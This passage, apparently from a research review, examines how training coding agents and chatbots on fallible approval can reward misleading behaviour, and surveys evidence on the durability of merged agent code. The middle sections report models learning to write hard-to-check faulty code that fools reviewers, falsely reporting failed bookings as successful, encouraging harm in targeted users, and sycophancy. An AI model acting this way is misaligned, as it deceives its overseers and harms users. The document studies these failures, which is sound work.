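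Training on one decision at a time should give an agent no reason to influence its reviewers, because the update for today's change doesn't include next month's approvals. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when training leaves it out like this, and they found that a second layer of selection can make agents act on it. In one test, an agent could give up some reward now to earn more in the next round, but its training counted only the current round. An agent trained alone almost never made the sacrifice. When the researchers trained many copies and repeatedly replaced the weakest with the strongest, the agents often did, because copies that had made the sacrifice earlier were now scoring better.

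Companies have a similar second layer when they compare versions over several weeks and keep the ones with the best acceptance rates. A version that happens to make its reviewers more lenient is more likely to be kept, even if no single training step rewarded it for doing so. Krueger and colleagues moved the copies between environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in their simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender, where the system still changed its users.

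Short-sighted training doesn't remove every incentive either. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a setting in which an action can change both the world and the person who judges it. In their example, a system loses 100 points the first time it shows Bob conspiracy theories, because he dislikes them, but he then becomes a believer and every later one earns 100. A system that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him. Clickbait brings reward immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further might not. Polished but faulty code is more like clickbait because it gets approved at the first review, so shortening the horizon doesn't discourage it.

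Carroll and colleagues also ask whose judgment should count when a person changes. A company could keep scoring its agent by January's standards, but that would ignore any good reasons reviewers had for changing their minds. The researchers compare eight possible rules and find a serious drawback in each. Code review is easier in one respect, because a reviewer might judge style differently in January and June but would call the shop's midnight bug a fault in either month once they saw it.

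### What would stabilize the loop

In this section's arithmetic, every change is either correct or faulty, a1 stays at 90%, all reviewers have the same habits, and acceptance is the whole reward. Most companies combine acceptance with tests, which catch some faults whatever the reviewers do. In that case, the relevant a0 is the reviewers' acceptance rate for faulty changes that the tests missed, which may well be higher than their rate for all faulty changes.

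Prompt, complete bug reports and a limit on how much each round of training can change the agent would both keep the loop from escalating. Reviewers become stricter again if they hear about the faults they let through, which holds a0 down. The limit gives people time to notice a change, though it also slows real improvement.

The most direct remedy is to make part of the reward independent of reviewers. Suppose a reliable check replaces the lenient reviewer's decision for a random fifth of changes. The average gap rises from 0.4 to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. Checking then adds 0.052 to the agent's reward and polishing adds 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048, so checking again adds more. The two add equal amounts when the reliable check decides about one change in six.

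Experiments by Egashira and colleagues give some support for this. Using a perfect grader for one training step in ten mostly repaired the runs that had stalled, but the run that had collapsed needed it for every second step. In most cases the models kept using the phrases that fooled the faulty grader but also learned to solve the problems. An agent trained this way might keep polishing its code, but it would also have a reason to check that the code works.

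## What do models learn when trained on approval that can be fooled?

The arithmetic above suggests that an agent can sometimes earn more reward by making faulty code look right than by fixing it. Researchers have tested this by training models on approval with known weaknesses and checking their outputs against correct answers. Most used approval from simple tests, simulated users or other language models, because real people's decisions are slow and expensive to collect.

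### A reward for passing two easy tests

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to code review. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a model on people's ratings. For the programming half of the study, the researchers taught a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate correct solutions to algorithmic puzzles. Each puzzle came with about 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

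The researchers didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train on, so they ran a pilot study to see how people check code. People mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts and higher than the 0.49 for the full set of tests.

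Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written by the model before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own inputs, and earned more for correct verdicts.

After the model was trained, the students' approval rate for its programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share of correct programs barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, their false acceptance rate (a0) rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

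Nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to faulty programs. Each extra approval adds an error if the program is faulty and removes one if it is correct, and errors rose by 14.4 points, almost exactly as much as approvals.

The students hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The rise in a0 is leniency by definition, but it isn't reviewer drift, because only the code had changed. Training added 18 points to a0, compared with the 15 that the previous section's example assumed polish would add. A company that sees a0 rise therefore can't assume that its reviewers have relaxed, because its agent's faults may have become harder to find.

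### How the programs changed

Before training, the model's faulty programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of the student's tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so the students had to rely on their tests instead of following the logic. They also contained fewer of the familiar mistakes the students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

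In one case, the original model wrote a clearly organized program that passed 58.3% of the puzzle's tests but failed the student's first test. The trained model's program for the same puzzle was written in disorganized loops and passed only 26.8% of the puzzle's tests. But it passed every test the student tried, so a reward based on the student's verdict would have been higher for the worse program.

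Training rewarded the model for handling easy inputs, which are also the ones people tend to check, so it could have misled them without intending to. If the online shop's agent had learned from reviewers who tested only midday orders, training would not have rewarded it for handling midnight orders correctly.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model that was rewarded only when its programs passed all the tests. More of its programs were correct, and it misled the students much less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the weak check caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

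The study was small. Nine of the ten students made more errors after the model was trained, but the result barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The students judged short, self-contained programs and knew nothing about their author, whereas a reviewer sees a change to a familiar project and often knows the agent's record. A current agent can also solve much harder problems than this model could, so it can earn approval honestly more often, but its faults may be harder to spot when it fails.

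### A dispute over the training setup

The other half of the study, on reading comprehension, gave a similar result, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined its code and found serious problems, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The model had to answer questions about a story and argue for its answers, but the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether the answer was right.

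Chandna and colleagues retrained one of the two reading setups with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little, but the reward hacking didn't return. They did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left information out on purpose, because real judges lack the time to check everything.

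The programming half had a milder version of the problem. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly 30–35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have pushed the model toward dense code, which would explain some of the loss of readability. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model without these limits, so nobody knows how large the effect would be. But the version rewarded for passing all the tests presumably had the same limits and misled people much less, so the limits probably don't explain most of the rise in false acceptance, though the 18-point figure may be too high.

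### Simulated users and false reports of success

The critics accept that training on user feedback can teach models to mislead. One of them, Micah Carroll, had helped lead an experiment that showed this in simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). In each round of training, a chatbot talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers updated the chatbot to favor highly rated replies, then collected new conversations with the updated version. This resembles Cursor's cycle for Composer, which uses real users.

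In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. During training, it learned to report that the booking had succeeded, question whether the trip was a good idea, or carry on as though nothing had gone wrong. A coding agent could similarly write in a pull request that it had tested a change when it hadn't. If reviewers were more likely to approve changes that came with this claim and seldom checked it, training would reward the claim.

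In another setting, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behavior, such as drug abuse. Even when only 2% of users rewarded that encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main version, the background information hinted that these users were gullible, but the researchers report that the result didn't depend on this. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

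Two remedies had mixed results:

- The researchers added examples of safe behavior to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior. They did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which could have made it look safer than it was.
- A second language model removed conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the false reports of success, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of making a booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

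The study's main weakness is that language models played all the users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the ratings were unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if a small minority of real users would give such ratings. The chatbots were small, mostly with 8 billion parameters, but harmful behavior also increased in a model with 27 billion.

### When some reviewers are stricter than others

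Code reviewers also differ in strictness, which could matter. In the previous section's example, checking its work earned the agent 0.07 with a strict reviewer and 0.04 with a lenient one, while polishing earned 0.06 with either. An agent that can't tell reviewers apart does best with whichever earns more on average. Polishing earns more only if over a third of the agent's reviews come from lenient reviewers.

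If the agent can tell strict reviewers from lenient ones, that threshold disappears. Even if only 2% of reviewers are lenient, the agent gets the most reward by checking its work for strict reviewers and polishing it for lenient ones. The lenient reviewers' a0 would rise by 15 points, but the average across all reviewers would rise by only 0.3 points, which a company would probably miss.

The agent would need some clue about who will review its work. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually harder to target than users, because the model has no information about them. Coding agents have much more information. They can read a project's contribution rules and see which tests it requires, and they may be able to see who assigned the task. Qi and colleagues found that projects differ greatly in how readily they merge agents' work.

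The agent could learn targeting without understanding any particular person. For example, it would only need to learn that careful checking earns less reward in projects without required tests. But if only 2% of reviews reward this behavior, the agent gets few chances to learn it, and in the coding example it gains little from each one. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which didn't involve code, gave much stronger encouragement.

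### When real users' ratings become a reward

Training on ratings has also caused trouble in a widely used product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's usual tests looked good before the release, and most of the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision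 it later called wrong.

The A/B test didn't reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it. OpenAI noticed within days because flattery is visible in the replies, whereas a hidden bug may take weeks to appear. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking people for feedback after they have seen how things turned out.

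Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trial at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies users would mark with a heart, and used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

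| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often left a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Trained on these hearts, the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes in the middle of a conversation, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is good evidence that training a model on a weak signal of approval can make real people approve of it more while making it less useful. The comparison with code review is limited, because users left hearts on only about one reply in a thousand, mostly in response to warmth, while reviewers are supposed to check a pull request before approving it.

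*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of another production chatbot, concludes that models trained to predict users' ratings are unsuitable as a direct reward. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so the prediction models favored long answers over questions. Composer's reward instead encouraged too many questions. The chatbot's developers still use the predictions as one of several scores for choosing between candidate replies.

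### Newer experiments with automatic reviewers

Since 2024, most experiments of this kind have used an automatic check or a language model as the reviewer, including several that involve code.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model answered school mathematics problems with most of its reasoning turned off and learned from a judge that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, and a panel of three that had to agree still accepted 55% of them. A second opinion therefore helps less if the reviewers share blind spots. The paper reports the same pattern in code, but there the researchers picked the judge's favorite from several candidate programs instead of training the model.

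*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent that looked for defects in code. It began to phrase its explanations the way the judge preferred, and its pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision at finding defects did not improve.

Habits learned from a weak check can also carry over to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned small models on examples from a number puzzle, trained them further with reinforcement learning, and measured how often they exploited the tests on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. For one coding model, this rate rose from 4% before training to 41% afterward. For another, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning.

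A high a0 for some kind of fault does little harm if the agent almost never makes that fault. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested whether researchers could predict which of a judge's mistakes a model would learn to exploit. In one run, the model produced the relevant kind of answer only 5 times in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the mistake. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites research in which models still made some gains when rewards were random or incorrect.

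### Has any experiment let reviewers become less strict?

No published experiment appears to have trained a coding agent on the decisions of real or simulated human reviewers who became less strict during training. Wen and colleagues used the same two tests throughout, and Williams and colleagues' simulated users kept the same standards. Rad and colleagues' graders, described in the previous section, had constant error rates within each run.

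The closest experiment, in Song, Cai and Zhao's *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), used AI reviewers. Several small coding models wrote programs, chose some of them, and trained on the chosen ones for five rounds. In one version, the model scored its own programs and kept the top quarter, so each round of training also changed the reviewer. In the clearest case, the model's scores for its own programs rose while its results on programming benchmarks fell. The researchers call this a rubber-stamp regime.

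They also prove that if a reviewer is equally likely to accept anything the model writes, so that the gap a1 − a0 is zero, training on the accepted programs is the same as training on all of them. One of their models came close to this case. By the fifth round, only 32.0% of the programs it chose for itself would run, compared with 33.4% when nobody reviewed them. A simple check that each program compiled raised the figure to 89.8%.

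Even so, the experiment doesn't show that an increasingly lenient reviewer caused the decline, because every version got worse, including those with a fixed check. The table gives the results for the same model.

| Review method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| No review, after five rounds | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Compile check, after five rounds | 9.8% | 12.7% |
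| Self-review, after five rounds | 12.2% | 7.1% |

Self-review performed best on one benchmark and worst on the other. It kept exactly a quarter of the programs each time, so unlike a human reviewer, it couldn't approve a larger share as its standards slipped.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) also trained a coding model together with the model that supplied its reward. The pass rate in training rose while the HumanEval score fell, and tighter limits on how far the model could change reduced the decline but didn't stop it. Because the code writer and the reward changed at the same time, the result can't isolate the effect of a less strict reviewer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns more generally that a model and its evaluator can settle on shared errors as they adapt to each other. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning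 for Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure how the meaning of scoring criteria shifts during training, but nobody has yet tested it.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulated people whose accuracy changes over time to study when a system should hand a decision to a person. It used records of people labeling 200 images in a row, including one who was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse, but the labels didn't serve as a reward.

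We therefore have to extrapolate from experiments with fixed reviewers. These experiments show that approval can rise without the work becoming more correct, even when reviewers don't become more lenient. Growing leniency would probably make this worse. But real reviewers can also learn an agent's habits and start catching faults they used to miss, which the students in Wen and colleagues' study had little chance to do.

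To separate these effects, researchers could train two copies of a coding agent on the same tasks, one with a simulated reviewer whose a0 stays at 20% and the other with a reviewer whose a0 climbs to 50%. Tests hidden from both the agents and the reviewers would then show whether the second agent had learned to write worse code or had only improved more slowly.

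## Does merged agent code hold up afterwards?

If reviewers were letting a lot of faulty agent code through, people would later have to revert or repair it. Researchers who followed merged agent code in public projects for periods between a few days and a year have not found large numbers of reverts. Agent code seems to last about as long as human code, though it may need somewhat more bug fixes. This is only indirect evidence about leniency, because the number of repairs also depends on how much faulty code the agents submitted and how many of the faults people eventually found.

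### Reverts within 90 days

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests from AIDev for 90 days. People reverted 6.1% of Codex's changes and 14.5% of Devin's, compared with 11.5% of those by human developers. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were too close to the human rate to tell apart.

Agents with higher merge rates tended to have fewer reverts. We ranked the five agents from most to least often merged, then from least to most often reverted. The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same order. We would expect this if better code was more likely to be merged.

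However, two random rankings of five agents would agree at least this closely about one time in 15. The agents also did different tasks in different projects, which could affect both merges and reverts. For example, Codex users mostly merge changes they requested themselves, and they may correct a faulty change rather than revert it. The comparison with human code has a similar weakness, because only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests came from projects that also supplied human ones.

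Kraishan may have counted some pull requests as reverted when they weren't. For each pull request, Kraishan looked at the file it changed most and searched for later commits to that file whose messages resembled a revert. The paper doesn't describe a check that those commits undid the pull request. If a developer reverted somebody else's change to the same file, the pull request might still count as reverted, which would make agents that work on frequently changed files look worse.

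Estimates of how often merged agent code needs repair depend heavily on whether each later fix is matched to the change it repairs. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for bug-fix pull requests that touched one of the same files within 30 days of a merge, and found at least one candidate for 22.9% of 4,505 merged agent pull requests. Two people labeled a sample of the candidates, and a language model judged the rest, agreeing with the human labels about as well as the two people had agreed with each other. By these labels, only 4.5% of the merged pull requests had a later fix for a problem they had introduced.

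| Agent | Merged | Reverted within 90 days | Verified fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 3.5% |

Fixes show the opposite pattern from reverts. Agents whose code people merged more often also needed more fixes, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. This evidence is also weak, because Cursor's figure comes from about 8 pull requests and Claude Code's from 2, and the data on fixes cover only projects with at least 500 stars. Still, someone could cite the reverts to argue that merge rates are informative, or the fixes to argue the opposite.

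A low revert rate can also mean that nobody looked for problems, since a developer who merges a change without reading it may not read it afterwards either. In Kraishan's data, only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests had review records, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's.

### How survival analysis works

People often repair code by editing a few lines, which a count of reverts misses. Several research groups have therefore tracked individual lines from the merge until somebody changes or deletes them. The analysis is difficult because many lines are still unchanged when the data end, and some of those have been in the project for a year and others for only a month.

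Suppose a project merges 100 lines. Developers change 10 of them in their first month. We have no later data for 30 of the unchanged lines, because they were merged more recently than the others. Developers change 6 of the remaining 60 in their second month. If we count all 100 lines, 84% survived, but this assumes that nobody changed the 30 lines after their first month. If we leave those 30 out, 77% survived, but this ignores the month they survived.

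Survival analysis uses each line for as long as there are data on it. The usual estimate, the Kaplan–Meier curve, multiplies the survival rates of successive periods:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to time t

Here n is the number of unchanged lines still under observation at the start of a period, and d is the number of those lines that developers change during the period. In the example, S is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

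To compare two groups, researchers use the hazard, which is the chance that a line that has survived until now changes at this moment. The hazard ratio (HR) is the agent's hazard divided by the human one:

agent hazard = HR × human hazard

A ratio of 1.5 means that if developers change 2 in every 1,000 surviving human lines on a given day, they change 3 in every 1,000 surviving agent lines. Over a period in which they change 30% of human lines, they change about 33% of agent lines if the ratio is 1.11 and about 26% if it is 0.83.

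Researchers usually estimate the hazard ratio with Cox regression, which can give each project its own underlying hazard. The model then compares agent lines only with human lines from the same project. This matters because some projects rewrite their code much more often than others.

Developers also change lines of good code to add features or tidy it up, so a hazard ratio above 1 doesn't by itself mean the code is worse.

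### Studies that disagree

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Within projects, the survival of agent and human lines did not clearly differ (hazard ratio for agent lines 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45). By contrast, the raw survival rate was higher for agent lines, at 75.8% compared with 65.6% for human lines. But the agent lines were newer on average, so developers had had less time to change them, and they were spread differently across projects.

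*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the lines added in each pull request's first commit were still intact after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits kept all their lines more often than those of any of the five agents, though the differences were small.

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev projects until the end of 2025. When they weighted pull requests equally, agent lines had a hazard ratio of 0.83, meaning developers changed them later than human lines in the same projects. When they weighted lines equally, the ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant.

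The length of the study may explain part of the conflict. In *Will It Survive?*, developers changed agent and human lines at about the same rate for the first two weeks (an agent-to-human ratio of 1.01), but after 90 days the ratio was 0.65. A study that stops at three weeks would miss most of that difference. Agent code could also have lasted longer because people had stopped working on it.

### How measurement choices decide the result

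The same three researchers later tested how much their answer depended on their methods. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 analyses of the same pull requests, each with a different combination of reasonable choices. Half compared Devin's code with human code, and half compared human code with code from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as a group, which the researchers call human-supervised agents.

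The method used to track a line as the file around it changes can affect the result. A simple method tracks the line by its number, but inserting a line at the top of the file shifts every number below it, so the method may report changes that never happened. A better method follows the line itself when it moves or when someone renames the file. The researchers checked about 300 lines by hand and found that 36% of the changes reported by the line-number method were real, compared with 99% for the better method. On the same sample of lines, switching to the better method moved Devin's hazard ratio from 0.99 to 1.29.

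Other choices moved the estimate even further. All the ratios in this table use the better tracking method and cover all of Devin's lines.

| How the researchers compared Devin with humans | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Every line counts once | 0.90 |
| Every pull request counts once | 1.19 |
| Every block of added lines counts once | 1.56 |
| Every line, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 |
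| Every line, including bundled and generated files | 0.39 |
| Every line, compared only within the same project | 1.06 |

Much of this comes from a single pull request, in which Devin added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme. Those lines make up about 42% of all Devin's lines in the data, and developers changed only 4.8% of them. The pull request makes Devin's code look durable when every line counts equally, but it has no more weight than any other if the count is by pull request.

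Bundled and generated files, which software produces automatically, also distort the comparison because rebuilding one can replace thousands of lines at once. Nearly all such lines in the data came from human pull requests, mostly from one file. Including them makes human code look short-lived when the project has only rebuilt a file.

The choice of comparison group matters because Devin and the other agents mostly worked in different projects, and projects vary widely. In one project, developers changed 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of the human lines; in another, they changed 73% and 1%, respectively. When a comparison mixes projects, differences between projects can easily look like differences between authors.

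The final choice is whether to treat lines of code as independent when estimating uncertainty. One commit can change thousands of lines, so those lines aren't thousands of separate pieces of evidence. Treating them as independent gives Devin's ratio of 0.90 a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.91, which looks precise and significant. Clustering by project, which allows for lines in the same project changing together, widens the interval to 0.43 to 1.89. The table shows how clustering affects the 88 results.

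| Agents and treatment of lines | Agent code lasts longer | No clear difference | Agent code changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, lines independent | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Devin, clustered by project | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Supervised agents, lines independent | 42 | 0 | 2 |
| Supervised agents, clustered by project | 24 | 19 | 1 |

If lines of code are treated as independent, a researcher could report that Devin's code is significantly more or less durable than human code. Accounting for clustering removes almost all of these significant results, leaving no more than the researchers got by shuffling the labels at random. But this doesn't show that Devin's code is as durable as human code, because only 31 projects contained both, and the comparison within projects could reliably detect only about a threefold difference.

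The direction was much more consistent for the supervised agents. Of the 44 estimates, 42 were below 1, and more were statistically significant than chance would produce. Copilot accounts for most of this pattern. Within the same projects, developers were about a third less likely to change a Copilot line than a human-written one at any given moment.

Copilot also has the lowest merge rate of the five agents, so maintainers may have rejected its weaker changes and kept the ones that would last. But Kraishan found that the files Copilot changed had less activity afterwards than those of any other group, so its code may also have lasted because it was in files that were edited less. The researchers partly accounted for this by adjusting for each file's age and recent activity. The estimates for the supervised agents stayed below 1, but the difference was significant only when trivial edits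 such as renaming didn't count as changes.

Results for the less common agents are too uncertain to use. The researchers' two studies included the same 44 merged pull requests from Cursor, but Cursor's hazard ratio was 1.81 in the first and 0.38 in the second, and both confidence intervals included 1.

They also applied other researchers' designs to their own data. Like Xia and Miller, they found no clear difference between agent and human code within projects when they pooled the agents. Using a design like that of Popescu and colleagues, they found that lines by Claude Code and Devin were less likely than human lines to survive three weeks, while lines by Codex and Copilot were more likely to. When they compared code only within projects, only Copilot's code clearly differed from human code, and it lasted longer.

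### Does agent code need more bug fixes?

Bug fixes are better evidence of poor review than changes of all kinds, and agent code needs somewhat more of them. Xia and Miller found that agent lines had a hazard ratio of 1.49, relative to human lines, for corrective changes, which are bug fixes, security fixes and reverts. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified fixes for 3.7% of agent pull requests and 2.3% of human ones merged over the same period. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones. In both studies, the absolute gap is only slightly more than 1 percentage point.

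These results depend on how researchers identify bug fixes. Xia and Miller relied mainly on the files changed and words in the commit message, and used a language model for unclear cases. Their labels matched one author's own labels in nearly all of 100 commits. When Rahman and colleagues tried to reproduce the result on their own data, simple keyword rules gave a hazard ratio of 0.68 for corrective changes, which would mean that agent code needed fewer fixes. Labels from language models gave 1.37, close to Xia and Miller's figure. Neither result was statistically significant, but the language models agreed with human labels much better than the keyword rules did, so the higher figure deserves more weight.

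Keywords can mislabel a commit as a bug fix. One commit's message begins with "fix" because it repaired a failing automated check, but it only restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. Agents also write many of the messages, and nearly half of the bug fixes to agent lines in Xia and Miller's data came from agents. If agents are more likely than people to call a change a fix, some of the gap is only a difference in wording.

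Some fixes may complete a task the agent had left unfinished. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, the agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes. In the re-analysis by Rahman and colleagues, Devin typically returned to its own code within three days. One of the researchers read 20 of those commits and found that 14 continued the work of the original pull request or belonged to the same series. An agent that delivers a feature in several steps, as the developer may have expected, will look as if it keeps repairing its mistakes.

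The gap in verified fixes could also come partly from the search method. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched only the pull requests in AIDev, which includes just a sample of human ones. People wrote 89% of the fixes found for human code, so a search that leaves out human pull requests would miss more of those fixes and make human code look better than it is.

Even so, agent code from this period probably needed somewhat more fixing than human code, since two studies with quite different methods found that it did. But this doesn't establish that reviewers were lenient. If agents submitted faulty changes more often than people did, reviewers who were equally strict with both would still approve more faulty changes from agents.

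### Faults that leave no trace

All these measures depend on somebody noticing a problem and changing the code. A developer may rewrite a faulty function while adding a feature and never mention the fault. The rewrite wouldn't count as a revert, and a study of bug fixes would probably miss it. A study of line survival would record the change but not the reason for it.

Code counts as a success if nobody notices its faults. If the online shop's accounts department had not compared two months of exports, the midnight bug would still be there and the agent's lines would have a perfect survival record. Faults in a feature that nobody uses would also go unnoticed. Rahman and colleagues acknowledged this problem in *Will It Survive?* and looked for signs that faults in agent code were surfacing late. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agent code and 32.5% of those that changed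 human code, a difference too small to suggest late faults. But they followed some lines for only five months, and faults that nobody had found by then would not appear in either figure.

This can make a lenient project look better than a strict one. In the earlier example, 13% of the code the strict reviewer accepted was faulty, compared with 29% after checking weakened. Suppose the strict reviewer's project has many users, who report half of the faults within 90 days. Developers then repair about 6.5 of every 100 merged changes. If the lenient reviewer's project has few users, who report only a tenth of the faults in that time, developers repair about 3 in 100, even though more than twice as many changes are faulty.

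Automated scanners can find some faults before users do, but studies that use them also disagree. Xia and Miller scanned commits for security weaknesses and found 14% more per line in agent code than in human code, and 51% more of the most serious kind. Kraishan searched for a short list of risky patterns and found at least one in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Xia and Miller's data extend almost a year later and cover more kinds of weakness, which may explain some of the difference. Neither scan would have found the midnight bug, because the code doesn't look dangerous.

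Dividing by size can also hide problems. Kraishan counted later commits to each pull request's most-changed file and divided by the number of lines the pull request had changed. Claude Code had a median of 0.5 commits per 100 lines, compared with 5.3 for humans, but its typical pull request was also almost ten times as long (495 lines against 52). Multiplying the medians gives about 2.5 later commits for a typical Claude Code pull request and 2.8 for a human one. This rough calculation suggests that most of Claude Code's apparent advantage comes from its longer pull requests.

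### Private code, incidents and vendor figures

All the studies above used public projects on GitHub, and most of their data come from 2025. Kraishan included only projects with more than 100 stars. Xia and Miller, whose data are the most recent and end in May 2026, accepted projects with as few as 10 stars. Agents have improved a good deal since the earliest of these merges, so the results are weak evidence about the code that current agents write.

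Results for companies' private code could differ in either direction. A business that monitors its software around the clock may find faults within minutes that a volunteer project might not hear about for months, so it would record more repairs even if its code were no worse. A business may also require stricter review or give agents more routine work, either of which could reduce the number of repairs.

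None of these studies measured incidents, which are failures serious enough to disrupt a service or harm its users. An incident affects their figures only if somebody changes the code in response, and developers may instead switch a feature off or restore an older release. When they do change the code, it counts the same as any other edit, so one faulty line that stops customers from paying would barely change a hazard ratio calculated from hundreds of thousands of lines.

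Companies that sell software for measuring developers' work have access to more code, but their figures should be read with care. GitClear analyzed about 153 million lines changed from 2020 to 2023. According to *Will It Survive?* by Rahman and colleagues, it reported that churn, the share of lines that developers revert or update within two weeks, rose as AI assistants spread. That doesn't show that the assistants caused the rise, and GitClear has a commercial interest in persuading companies to monitor their code. In the 2025 data in *Will It Survive?*, developers changed 9.6% of human lines within two weeks, compared with 8.3% of the supervised agents' lines and 12.0% of Devin's. So agent code did not have consistently higher churn than human code from the same period.

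### Do lenient reviewers leave more defects behind?

None of the studies in this section followed the same reviewers as their approvals rose and checked whether the code they approved needed more repairs, so the studies can't connect leniency with later defects.

Xia and Miller came closest by comparing whole projects. They estimated a separate hazard ratio for agent code in each of 177 projects and tested whether six project characteristics explained the differences. Only the share of pull requests merged without review had a statistically significant association. For every 10 percentage point increase in that share, the hazard ratio was about 6% higher on average. Agent lines therefore tended to change sooner, relative to human lines, in projects that skipped review more often.

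This fits the idea that review stops bad code, but the evidence is weak. The association was barely significant, and all six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. The hazard ratio was based on changes of every kind, so it may only reflect that some teams merge early and revise later. The finding also concerns skipped review, which is different from lenient review.

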